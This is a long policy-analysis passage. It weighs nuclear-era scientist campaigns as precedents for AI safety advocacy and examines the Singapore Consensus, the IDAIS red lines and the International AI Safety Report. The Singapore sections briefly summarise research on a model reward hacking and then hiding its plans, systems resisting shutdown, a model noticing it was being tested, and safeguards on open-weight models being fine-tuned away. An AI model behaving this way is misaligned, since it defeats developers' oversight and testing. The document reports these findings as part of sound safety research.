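An evaluation done too early can miss influence that takes decades to appear. Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, and an evaluation after the first decade would have found almost nothing. They also argued that new procedures can gradually change what governments accept, without anyone intending it. Regular UN meetings on AI could have this effect in the 2030s even if the first one changed no policy.

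Advocates who claim that a forum works slowly can explain away any failure by saying it is too early to tell. Such a claim should name traces that would already be visible if it were true, such as permanent staff, a funded yearly report, or wording that later documents repeat. If those are missing, the claim has failed a hoop test, which is a test a claim must pass to remain plausible.

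## What earlier scientist-led movements achieved

Influence that builds slowly is easier to judge in older campaigns, because decades have passed and some governments have opened their archives. The closest precedents for AI risk advocacy are the scientists' campaigns against nuclear weapons. Eminent researchers, some of whom had helped build the bomb, led these campaigns and worked across borders while their governments were in an arms race.

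### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the dangers of nuclear war that called for an end to the arms race. It inspired a meeting two years later in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries discussed nuclear weapons. The Pugwash Conferences still take place. Participants attend as individuals, but they can pass on what they hear to contacts in their governments. Diplomats call such unofficial talks Track II diplomacy.

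Both superpowers were suspicious of Pugwash. American critics called it a Communist front, and Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *H-Diplo Article Review*. In the early 1960s the State Department barred scientists who advised the US disarmament agency from holding separate talks with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash. Moscow tried to control its own delegation. Even so, some of the American scientists stayed in close contact with the White House.

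Supporters credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the August 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had spent years on how to detect cheating. According to an article in Physics Today, President Eisenhower insisted in 1958 that scientists agree on a monitoring system before political talks began, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed technical talks as a way to delay. That spring the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own, which put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified American documents. Experts from both sides then met in Geneva to study how to detect explosions from air samples, sound, earth tremors and electromagnetic signals. The governments set up this conference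 themselves, so it shows that they needed scientific advice but is little evidence of whether campaigning scientists influenced them.

Pugwash's contribution is hard to find in the treaty. British Pugwash (2025) points to a 1962 meeting where American and Soviet scientists developed the "black box", a sealed set of instruments for monitoring earth tremors remotely. But black boxes were mainly for detecting underground tests, which the treaty left legal. The two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union was still offering only three a year and the United States wanted seven (Brac, *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, 1984).

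Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, gave Pugwash more credit. In a 1972 Soviet document, he listed the test ban among six agreements that he thought had grown out of Pugwash proposals. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University who worked in the Moscow archives, quotes the document in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023). Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support for Pugwash, so he had a reason to overstate its influence.

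Fear explains the timing of the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests better than new scientific advice does. In 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Khrushchev to keep a moratorium on testing. According to *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017), Khrushchev refused, saying he needed tests to show that the Americans could not intimidate him. He accepted the ban two years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had sobered both sides. President Kennedy also used an unofficial messenger who was not a scientist, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, whom he twice sent to Khrushchev to restart the talks. Pietrobon (2016) argues that historians have overlooked Cousins.

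### The missile defence treaty of 1972

The case for Pugwash is stronger on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, and later one. American scientists had concluded that such defences would speed up the arms race, because a rival's cheapest response would be to build more warheads. They had also concluded that defences would make a crisis more dangerous, because a country that struck first might be able to stop the weakened counterattack.

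Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argued that American scientists convinced Soviet colleagues of this and that those colleagues influenced their leaders. Rani's Effective Altruism Forum essay, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, checked each step of Evangelista's account.

Good evidence shows that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. The scientists could hardly have had these conversations without their Pugwash contacts. In *Arms Control Physics*, Frank von Hippel, a physicist who took part in later talks of this kind, named Millionshchikov and the fusion researcher Lev Artsimovich as two who helped persuade their government.

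It is less clear what the Soviet leaders heard. The scientists had personal and institutional connections to them, but Rani found very little evidence of direct appeals, partly because Soviet policymaking was secret. Soviet officials later used the American argument about stability in negotiations, perhaps because they believed it or because the Americans would find it familiar.

The leaders might also have signed without the scientists. Rani thought it about equally likely that Soviet leaders already believed missile defence would not work, and so would give up almost nothing by signing a treaty, or that they still had hopes for it and the scientists' warnings were crucial. If so, Pugwash had at most about a one-in-two chance of being decisive, even in what may be its best-documented success, though that would still be a large effect for a series of meetings.

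Evangelista's other explanations include the rough equality between the two arsenals and the cost of the arms race to the weaker Soviet economy. Access also mattered, because Soviet leaders respected scientists and listened to them, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista found that activists in Russia became freer to promote their policies after 1989 but less effective. Scientists may find it easier to influence a closed government with a few trusted advisers than an open one, provided they know the advisers.

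The American government had approached Moscow about arms control talks, so the American scientists were helping to persuade the Soviets to accept something Washington already wanted. AI advocates who work in Geneva to influence Washington have a harder task, because Washington is the side that needs persuading. The ABM Treaty also did not last, as President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002.

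### Nuclear winter and the physicians

In 1980 American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which warned that medicine could do almost nothing for the victims of a nuclear attack. One co-founder, the cardiologist Evgenii Chazov, treated Soviet leaders. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published the theory of nuclear winter. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet, so a nuclear war might also kill people in countries that no bomb had hit.

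While President Reagan was expanding the American arsenal, Sagan campaigned to persuade him to reconsider. Sagan hired a public relations firm, toured college campuses and warned tens of millions of television viewers, according to Knoblauch (2014) in *H-Diplo Article Review*. Few members of Congress responded.

The Pentagon accepted that nuclear war could cause severe global cooling but saw no need to re-examine its strategy. At a congressional hearing in March 1985, Sagan said he would give the Pentagon's nuclear winter study a "D" or perhaps a "C minus", and Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, called Sagan's testimony shallow and demagogic (Los Angeles Times, *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*). A report for the Pentagon that year found that American planners ignored smoke and dust when they chose targets (Los Angeles Times, *Report Warns Pentagon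 of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*).

Some officials even took the theory as support for their existing policies. NTI (2023), a group that works to reduce nuclear threats, describes policymakers who thought nuclear winter would be so terrible that the United States should strengthen deterrence. The historian Lawrence Badash, whose work Knoblauch summarises, argued that the Reagan administration also used nuclear winter to promote its missile defence programme. A government can therefore accept scientists' account of a danger and still reject their remedy. Similarly, an official who believed that AI might escape human control could conclude that his own country must build it first.

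Historians disagree about how much the nuclear winter theory achieved. Badash concluded that it did little to shape policy. Rubinson argued in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014) that it influenced the American debate and resonated in the Soviet Union. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev mentioned Sagan as a major influence when he met Reagan in 1988, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. But he said this at a friendly summit, after the two had already signed a major treaty. At the end of 1984, American intelligence analysts admitted that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought of the theory, according to The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*.

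Scientists had a clearer influence on that treaty, which eliminated about 2,700 medium- and intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev had refused to cut missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on missile defence. In February 1987 von Hippel and a Soviet physicist, Evgeny Velikhov, organised a scientists' forum in Moscow, where Sakharov argued that Gorbachev should drop this condition because the American defences would never be very effective. Two weeks later the Soviet leadership dropped it for medium-range missiles. Gorbachev wrote in a book published that year that he and his colleagues had discussed the forum's results before deciding.

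This is nearly conclusive evidence of the scientists' influence, but Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev also sent him a memo the day before the leadership met, urging the same change mainly because of public opinion in Europe and the United States. Von Hippel, who had an interest in the forum's success, reports the memo himself. Gorbachev also had political reasons to flatter his foreign guests in print. Still, Sakharov's advice was much easier to act on than Sagan's warning because it dealt with one obstacle in a negotiation that both governments wanted to finish.

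### Ozone and climate

Protecting the ozone layer is the success that environmental advocates cite most. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Producers attacked the theory, and European governments resisted controls longer than the United States, which banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and from 1990 they strengthened this to a full phase-out. Almost every country joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

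Haas, who developed the theory of epistemic communities, gave much of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and the officials who shared their views. These officials held posts in the US Environmental Protection Agency, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme, so they could turn the science into a negotiating position. Even the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, eventually supported strict controls.

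The chemical industry had its own reasons to support international limits on CFCs. American producers already faced domestic limits and a lawsuit that could lead to more, and they preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986 and expected to sell the replacements. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Scientists supplied the reason to act, but Reagan probably would not have agreed to the same cuts without the prospect of substitutes.

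Scientific agreement has had much less effect on greenhouse gases. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, partly because officials in Washington were wary of leaving the subject to independent scientists. Researchers write its reports without pay, and governments approve each summary line by line. The first report, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate convention of 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target, and President Trump has withdrawn the United States from it twice.

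Few historians doubt that the climate panel kept climate change on the diplomatic agenda and gave negotiators a common set of facts. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990, when those fuels ran most of the world's economy and had no cheap replacement. Where emissions have fallen, some of the decline came from national subsidies, factory closures, and cheaper gas, wind and solar power. The climate panel is therefore a good precedent for informing governments about AI, the main job of the new UN Panel, but a discouraging one for changing what they do.

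### Treaties without the great powers

Two other campaigns went ahead without the great powers. Aid workers, surgeons and veterans led the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, using medical evidence of what the mines did to civilians. They first worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 1996 the members agreed only to weak new limits. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban outside that convention, and they signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

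The Mine Ban Treaty still changed a great deal, because many of the states that joined had mines, and they destroyed tens of millions of them. The treaty probably also added to the stigma that made some states outside it more careful, though the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. Armies that had alternatives could give up mines without losing much. The treaty's weakness became clear after Russia, which had never joined, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left, citing the threat from Russia.

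The nuclear ban treaty followed the same approach. The physicians' movement had launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in 2007, and campaigners worked with Austria, Mexico and other governments to move the issue into the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has since joined the treaty or scrapped a warhead because of it. Supporters can point to some banks and pension funds that stopped investing in nuclear weapons producers, though such policies often have several causes.

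A treaty that a weapon's main holders have not joined mainly affects its own members. An AI treaty without the United States and China would not reach most of the leading developers unless its members made access to their customers, investors and data centres conditional on following its rules.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the closest precedent in subject matter. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, and not all of them use AI. Since 2014, governments have discussed them under the same convention through which they failed to ban landmines. The campaigners are mostly human rights and disarmament groups, but AI researchers have supported them, and the Future of Life Institute has long worked on the issue.

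On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a report with elements for a future instrument, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Before the convention's review conference in November, campaigners asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations.

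The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) counted nearly 100 states in favour of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, put the number above 100. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and under the consensus rule a single objection was enough to block an agreement. Russian procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

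After all-night talks, the convention's 128 states agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not promise that it would be binding. The experts will recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. She called the outcome a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn, who led the nuclear ban campaign when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

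Thirteen years after the subject first came up at the UN, the campaign has secured a place on the agenda and a text, but no new obligation. Nakamitsu has a point that a mandate to work on an instrument is more than another round of discussion. The willing states could also leave and write their own treaty, as states did on landmines, but the United States and Russia would almost certainly not join.

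### Conditions for success

Four conditions seem to separate the campaigns that got great powers to accept limits from those that did not. The entries below are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Ally inside a key government | Verifiable limits | Cheap substitute | Great power in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes, above ground | Underground tests | Both superpowers | Atmospheric tests by the three parties ended |
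| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes, by satellite | More offensive missiles | Both superpowers | Limits held until 2002 |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Few in Washington | No specific limit proposed | No | No | Attention, disputed effect on policy |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | Yes, in Moscow | Yes, with inspections | Other nuclear missiles | Both superpowers | About 2,700 missiles eliminated |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Yes, few producers | Yes, within a few years | United States | CFCs phased out |
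| Climate treaties, from 1992 | Some | Largely | Not at first | United States on and off | Targets, but higher emissions |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Yes, in Canada | Partly | For many armies | Britain and France only | Members destroyed stocks, some later left |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | None in the nuclear states | Not without the nuclear states | No | No | No warheads removed |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Not in Washington or Moscow | Difficult | No | No | Talks until 2028 |

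In the successful cases, governments also gave up things they could replace or no longer much wanted. Kennedy and Khrushchev moved their tests underground, and the ABM Treaty let both sides keep building nuclear missiles.

Nine cases cannot show which condition matters most. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and most of these do not appear in the table. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a government that favours a treaty will usually have officials who support it. Support from a great power is partly what the scientists were trying to achieve, so counting it as a cause is somewhat circular. The cases are also famous campaigns, and an arms control researcher who commented on Rani's essay warned against choosing a case because it succeeded. Rani replied that the study was meant to show how much such talks can achieve at their best, not what they typically achieve.

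The table is better evidence of how scientist-led movements succeed than of how likely they are to succeed. It suggests which conditions advocates should look for in AI, where those conditions are only partly met.

AI risk advocates have some allies inside governments, such as staff at the British and American testing institutes, but neither institute gives scientists the kind of access to a head of government that Velikhov had to Gorbachev.

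Some limits on AI could be verified, because training the largest models takes big data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count. A ban on AI that improves itself would be much harder to check, because the forbidden activity is software running inside a company's own computers, whereas sealed instruments could record an underground explosion from outside.

Developers sell capability, so they have no cheap substitute for a more capable model. Narrower limits are easier to accept because a company loses few customers by refusing to help with biological weapons, and a government gives up little by keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. If the older cases are any guide, agreements on such limits are more likely than a halt to development, but they would leave most of the loss-of-control risk in place.

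The United States remains the main obstacle to binding rules, and the European Union, which favours them, has few of the leading developers. Evangelista raised more questions about China than he answered. Soviet leaders had a weakening economy and few other contacts with American scientists, whereas China's economy is growing and its scientists meet Americans often, so another dialogue would stand out less. He did not know whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders.

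Poorer countries supplied much of the support for the landmine and nuclear bans, but AI safety is a harder cause for them to back. Landmines had injured people in many of the countries that voted to ban them, while most governments still see AI mainly as a technology they want more of. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had suspected "safety" was a way to deny them AI, as they felt the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had denied them nuclear technology. She saw more agreement on safety now.

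## The scientific consensus documents and their uptake

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) argued that safety research would help people "embrace AI with confidence" and leave "maximal space for innovation". It asked for research and cooperation, not restrictions, so governments that suspect "safety" is a way to deny them AI may find it easier to accept than most documents on the subject.

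Chinese and Western scientists who met in smaller groups at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) asked for much more. How much scientists ask for seems to depend on how many people must agree and who invited them.

### Writing the Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore at the government's invitation. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had prepared a draft for consultation. It drew on the first International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government bodies. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text over several rounds. The drafters did not mention a vote, so they presumably decided themselves what counted as "broad consensus".

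The contributors included staff from leading American developers, Chinese universities, and the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan, Korea and Singapore. They all took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's name on the list does not commit OpenAI to anything.

They sorted the research into three areas. One is risk assessment, which means finding out how likely and severe a harm would be. One method that needs more work is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without an AI system's help. Researchers also need ways for outsiders to test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Ideally, the testers would have no direct access to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer would not know exactly which tests they ran.

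Development covers how to build a system that does what people want. A model may learn "reward hacking", scoring well without doing the task its developers intended. In one case the contributors cited, a model wrote "let's hack" and then found ways to pass automated tests of its code without solving the problem. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them. Anyone can download and alter open-weight models, and researchers could often undo their safeguards with only dozens of steps of further training on harmful data.

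Control covers what people can do once a system is running. Researchers hope weaker AI systems can help supervise stronger ones, for example by having two strong systems debate each other, but this may not work for systems far more capable than humans. They also want reliable off-switches. A system can be hard to shut down if it runs in many places or is doing something critical, such as driving a car, and a future system might resist being shut down.

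The contributors left out policy research, though they wrote that technical solutions were necessary but not sufficient. They gave no direct reason, but their discussion of "areas of mutual interest" suggests one. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but still share safety information, because accidents hurt both. Similarly, American and Chinese developers could both benefit from better tests for dangerous capabilities, whereas a rule about who may train a large model would probably favour one of them.

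### The 2026 edition

A second meeting in Singapore produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a new edition that Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote with a third lead writer and a larger committee.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April, 11 countries | 18–19 May, 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 members | 14, including a Singaporean official and the head of an industry body |
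| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Policy | Outside the scope | Still outside, but with a guide that sorts the research by policy area |
| Loss of control | Experts disagree widely about how likely it is | Models' behaviour already makes safety tests harder to trust |
| AI agents | One topic among many | A companion report with ten principles for managing them |

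Societal resilience, meaning how well a society withstands and recovers from AI-related harm, was a short part of the control section in 2025. The contributors later gave it its own section because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough. The companion report deals with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. Its principles include giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

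The later edition expresses more alarm, stating that an AI-enabled biological attack on a major scale "may be possible within months or years". It also describes tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, in which one of Anthropic's Claude models often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developers'.

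Yet some of the wording became milder. The 2025 document had a section on the "AGI and ASI control problem", where AGI means AI that roughly matches humans and ASI means AI that far exceeds them. The corresponding section in 2026 is about "highly capable AI systems". The contributors did not explain the change, which may be stylistic.

They also became more open about the limits of a research agenda. Casper and Mindermann wrote that a lack of scientific progress might not be the main obstacle to managing risk, since researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives had not made companies do it. If so, the contributors agreed on a less important subject than the one they set aside. The contributors also admitted that they did not all agree on how to rank the research, which is a large gap in a document about priorities.

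### The Chinese and Western dialogues

IDAIS first met near Oxford in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. In Beijing the following March, about two dozen people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer.

The signatories wanted five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, take actions to gain undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. The fifth was that no system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four.

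They also explained how governments could enforce these limits. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers would have to show that their systems would not exceed the limits.

The scientists repeated several of these demands in Venice in September 2024. In the text, which Noema published as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they again suggested tying market access to global standards and referred to the Beijing red lines. They also called for international agreements on how to respond to AI emergencies.

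The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception. About thirty signatories, including an Anthropic researcher, warned that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises their demands as compulsory safety evaluations and monitoring, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" coordinated by an international body, and research on systems that are safe by design. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026.

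### A report that governments commissioned

The countries at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second followed on 3 February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. The UN Panel produces a separate report.

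Governments approve the IPCC's summaries but not Bengio's report, so they cannot weaken its text, and scientists have more reason to trust it. But governments find it harder to reject findings they have approved, and those backing Bengio's report have not committed themselves in this way. *International AI safety report 2026*, a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments also have little in it to reject.

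The experts include their disagreements in the text, which tells readers more than a compromise sentence that everyone could sign. In a passage that Tegmark and colleagues quoted, the first edition reported broad agreement that existing AI could not yet escape human control. It added that some experts thought such an escape implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

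The United States apparently did not back the 2026 edition. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a post on the personal blog Equitable Futures, reported that the US had refused, while Britain and China gave their support. A personal blog is weak evidence, but the number of backers is consistent with its account. Tegmark and colleagues wrote that 33 governments backed the first edition, while Casper and Mindermann counted 29 national governments behind the second. The 33 probably included the UN, the OECD and the EU, so the number of countries would have fallen from 30 to 29, though the counts don't show which country left or why.

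### What agreement cost

Many of the same people helped write the Beijing statement and the Singapore Consensus, so comparing the two gives some idea of what scientists leave out of a document when more people have to agree on it.

| Subject | Beijing, 2024 | Singapore, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Developers and governments should put "at least one third of their AI R&D budget in safety" | "accelerated investment in research is required" |
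| Red lines | AI must not improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance" | Researchers should work on "technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" |
| Burden of proof | "The onus should be on developers" to show that they will not cross the lines | Researchers should study how a developer could "convincingly demonstrate that their system is safe" |
| Enforcement | "Access to global markets should be conditioned" on meeting global standards | Special hardware could help in "verifying compliance, even for international agreements" |

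The scientists in Singapore kept all four subjects but no longer said who had to do what. A finance minister could check whether a budget met the earlier one-third target, but almost any increase in spending would count as "accelerated investment".

The need for agreement explains only part of this, because the Singapore participants had set out to write a research agenda. Still, so many companies and governments might not have sent people if the agenda had covered policy. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting in Athens, takes the opposite approach. The organisers listed specific red lines in seven areas, from biological weapons to children's safety, and warned that these "do not represent full consensus among participants".

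One criticism of consensus documents is that a text acceptable to a hundred people from rival companies and countries may contain little that any of them would have to act on. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, made a related complaint after Hinton spoke in Shanghai. Scientists and officials from China, the United States and Europe had "nodded gravely" at his warning, but Dong argued that their "apparent consensus" hid a paradox, and that conference after conference had already identified shared risks. Dong writes for a Tsinghua research centre and seems to be the Ting Dong of Tsinghua who contributed to one of these consensus documents, the 2025 Singapore text.

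Defenders can reply that even minimal agreement is informative when it is between people who work for rivals. Engineers from Huawei, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic who contributed to the 2026 edition wanted better tests for biological misuse, so a government can fund such tests without much fear of helping a competitor. The 2026 edition also contains claims that many people would dispute, including the warning about a biological attack and a statement that treating AI as a race between great powers serves nobody's population. The Beijing signatories showed that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on precise demands. The criticism is fair when applied to the documents' treatment of money and obligations, but weaker when applied to their description of the danger.

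Another objection is that the organisers selected people who already agreed. Six of the eight people on the 2025 Singapore committee had earlier signed an IDAIS statement. LeCun, the best-known critic of the loss-of-control scenario, did not contribute to either edition. A consensus among invited participants is poor evidence of what the whole field thinks. Only surveys that sample researchers more widely can show that.

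The organisers did involve people from outside their usual circle. By 2026, eight of the 14 committee members were IDAIS signatories, a smaller share than the year before. Contributors to both editions included Rumman Chowdhury, whose work centres on present harms, and staff of companies that might have to pay for more testing. Governments nominated the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, so Bengio could not freely choose its members, though the panel did not control the text.

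Addressing one of these two criticisms makes the other harder to avoid. Organisers who invite a small group of like-minded scientists can get precise demands, as in Beijing, but critics will say they determined the outcome by choosing who took part. Including industry, officials and doubters makes the agreement more representative but the text vaguer. The Safety Report avoids part of this problem by recording disagreement, but only because it makes no recommendations.

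### Uptake

All three sets of documents have received attention. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR.AI, whose chief executive signed the statement. Officials can express enthusiasm at a private meeting without committing to anything, and organisers have an interest in reporting it. In Britain, Kyle cited the Safety Report when he changed the remit of the AI Security Institute. A Chinese-language report from Fudan University cites the 2026 edition's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, partly to question the assumptions behind such frameworks. Two Fudan professors had signed the Shanghai statement, so this interest is not entirely independent either.

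The Safety Report also has a place on the international agenda, as a continuing series with a panel of government nominees. According to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026), its findings would inform discussions at the AI summit in India that February. But governments themselves put the report on the agenda when they commissioned it, before any of it was published. Likewise, Singapore's decision to hold a second meeting shows that its government thought the first one worthwhile, but Singapore was already committed to the subject.

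The statement that IDAIS scientists signed in Shanghai is very unlikely to have influenced the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China's government released at the World AI Conference in the same city. The scientists met from 22 to 25 July 2025, and the Fudan report dates the plan to 26 July, so officials had almost certainly finished it before the scientists signed. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* found detailed safety proposals in the plan but said it was unclear whether the government would carry them out. It also reported that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's top leadership on AI that April, warned at the conference about AI that improves itself, so Chinese leaders had an adviser of their own with similar worries. The earlier Beijing and Venice statements could have had some effect on the plan, but showing it would require drafts or testimony from the plan's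 writers.

Government testing institutes seem a more promising route. Britain, the United States, Singapore, Korea and several other countries have linked theirs in an international network since late 2024. Singapore and Korea jointly tested AI agents on 12 everyday tasks in areas such as customer service, according to the web page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The agents sometimes mishandled sensitive data while completing a task, so the testers concluded that checking only whether an agent completes its task is not enough.

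Governments carried out this exercise, and the Singapore Consensus calls for tests of this kind. But the institutes did not present the exercise as a result of the Consensus, and businesses that want to use AI agents have their own reasons to worry about leaked data. The institutes could also have influenced the Consensus. Staff from Korea's institute contributed to the 2026 edition, and the institutes' experience with agents may have helped shape the companion report. No one from the American institute was listed as a contributor to either edition, so the Consensus's ideas would have to reach it some other way.

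There is even weaker evidence that the Consensus has created obligations for governments. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped organise the meeting, called the 2025 edition a "powerful tool" for governments that want to build safety into their AI strategies. They had good reason to name any law, research fund or national strategy that had changed because of it, but they named none. They mentioned Southeast Asian guides on AI governance but did not attribute them to the Consensus. They may have written too soon to see such changes, since a government needs a year or more to change a research budget.

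A year later, Casper and Mindermann reported in their summary that investment in AI capabilities still outpaced safety efforts, and they did not credit the first edition with any new funding. They also described frontier models as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. In 2024 the Beijing signatories had asked that no AI system be able to carry out autonomous cyberattacks that would cause serious losses, and developers had since moved closer to building one that could.

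## Safety researchers in the drafting of the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission, the EU's executive, put Bengio and several other safety researchers in charge of writing part of the EU Code, which gave them a more direct role than they had in any government's response to a consensus document. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission enforces the underlying legal duties with fines. The drafters published their drafts, so readers can compare their first proposals with the final text.

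### What the AI Act requires and what signing offers

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document the models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order.

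Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to their supervisor, the Commission's AI Office (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 55 sets out these duties but doesn't list the risks a developer must look for, and its only deadline for reporting an incident is "without undue delay". The Code supplies these details. Developers who sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those who prove compliance in other ways, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer that refuses to sign must convince the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

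### The drafters

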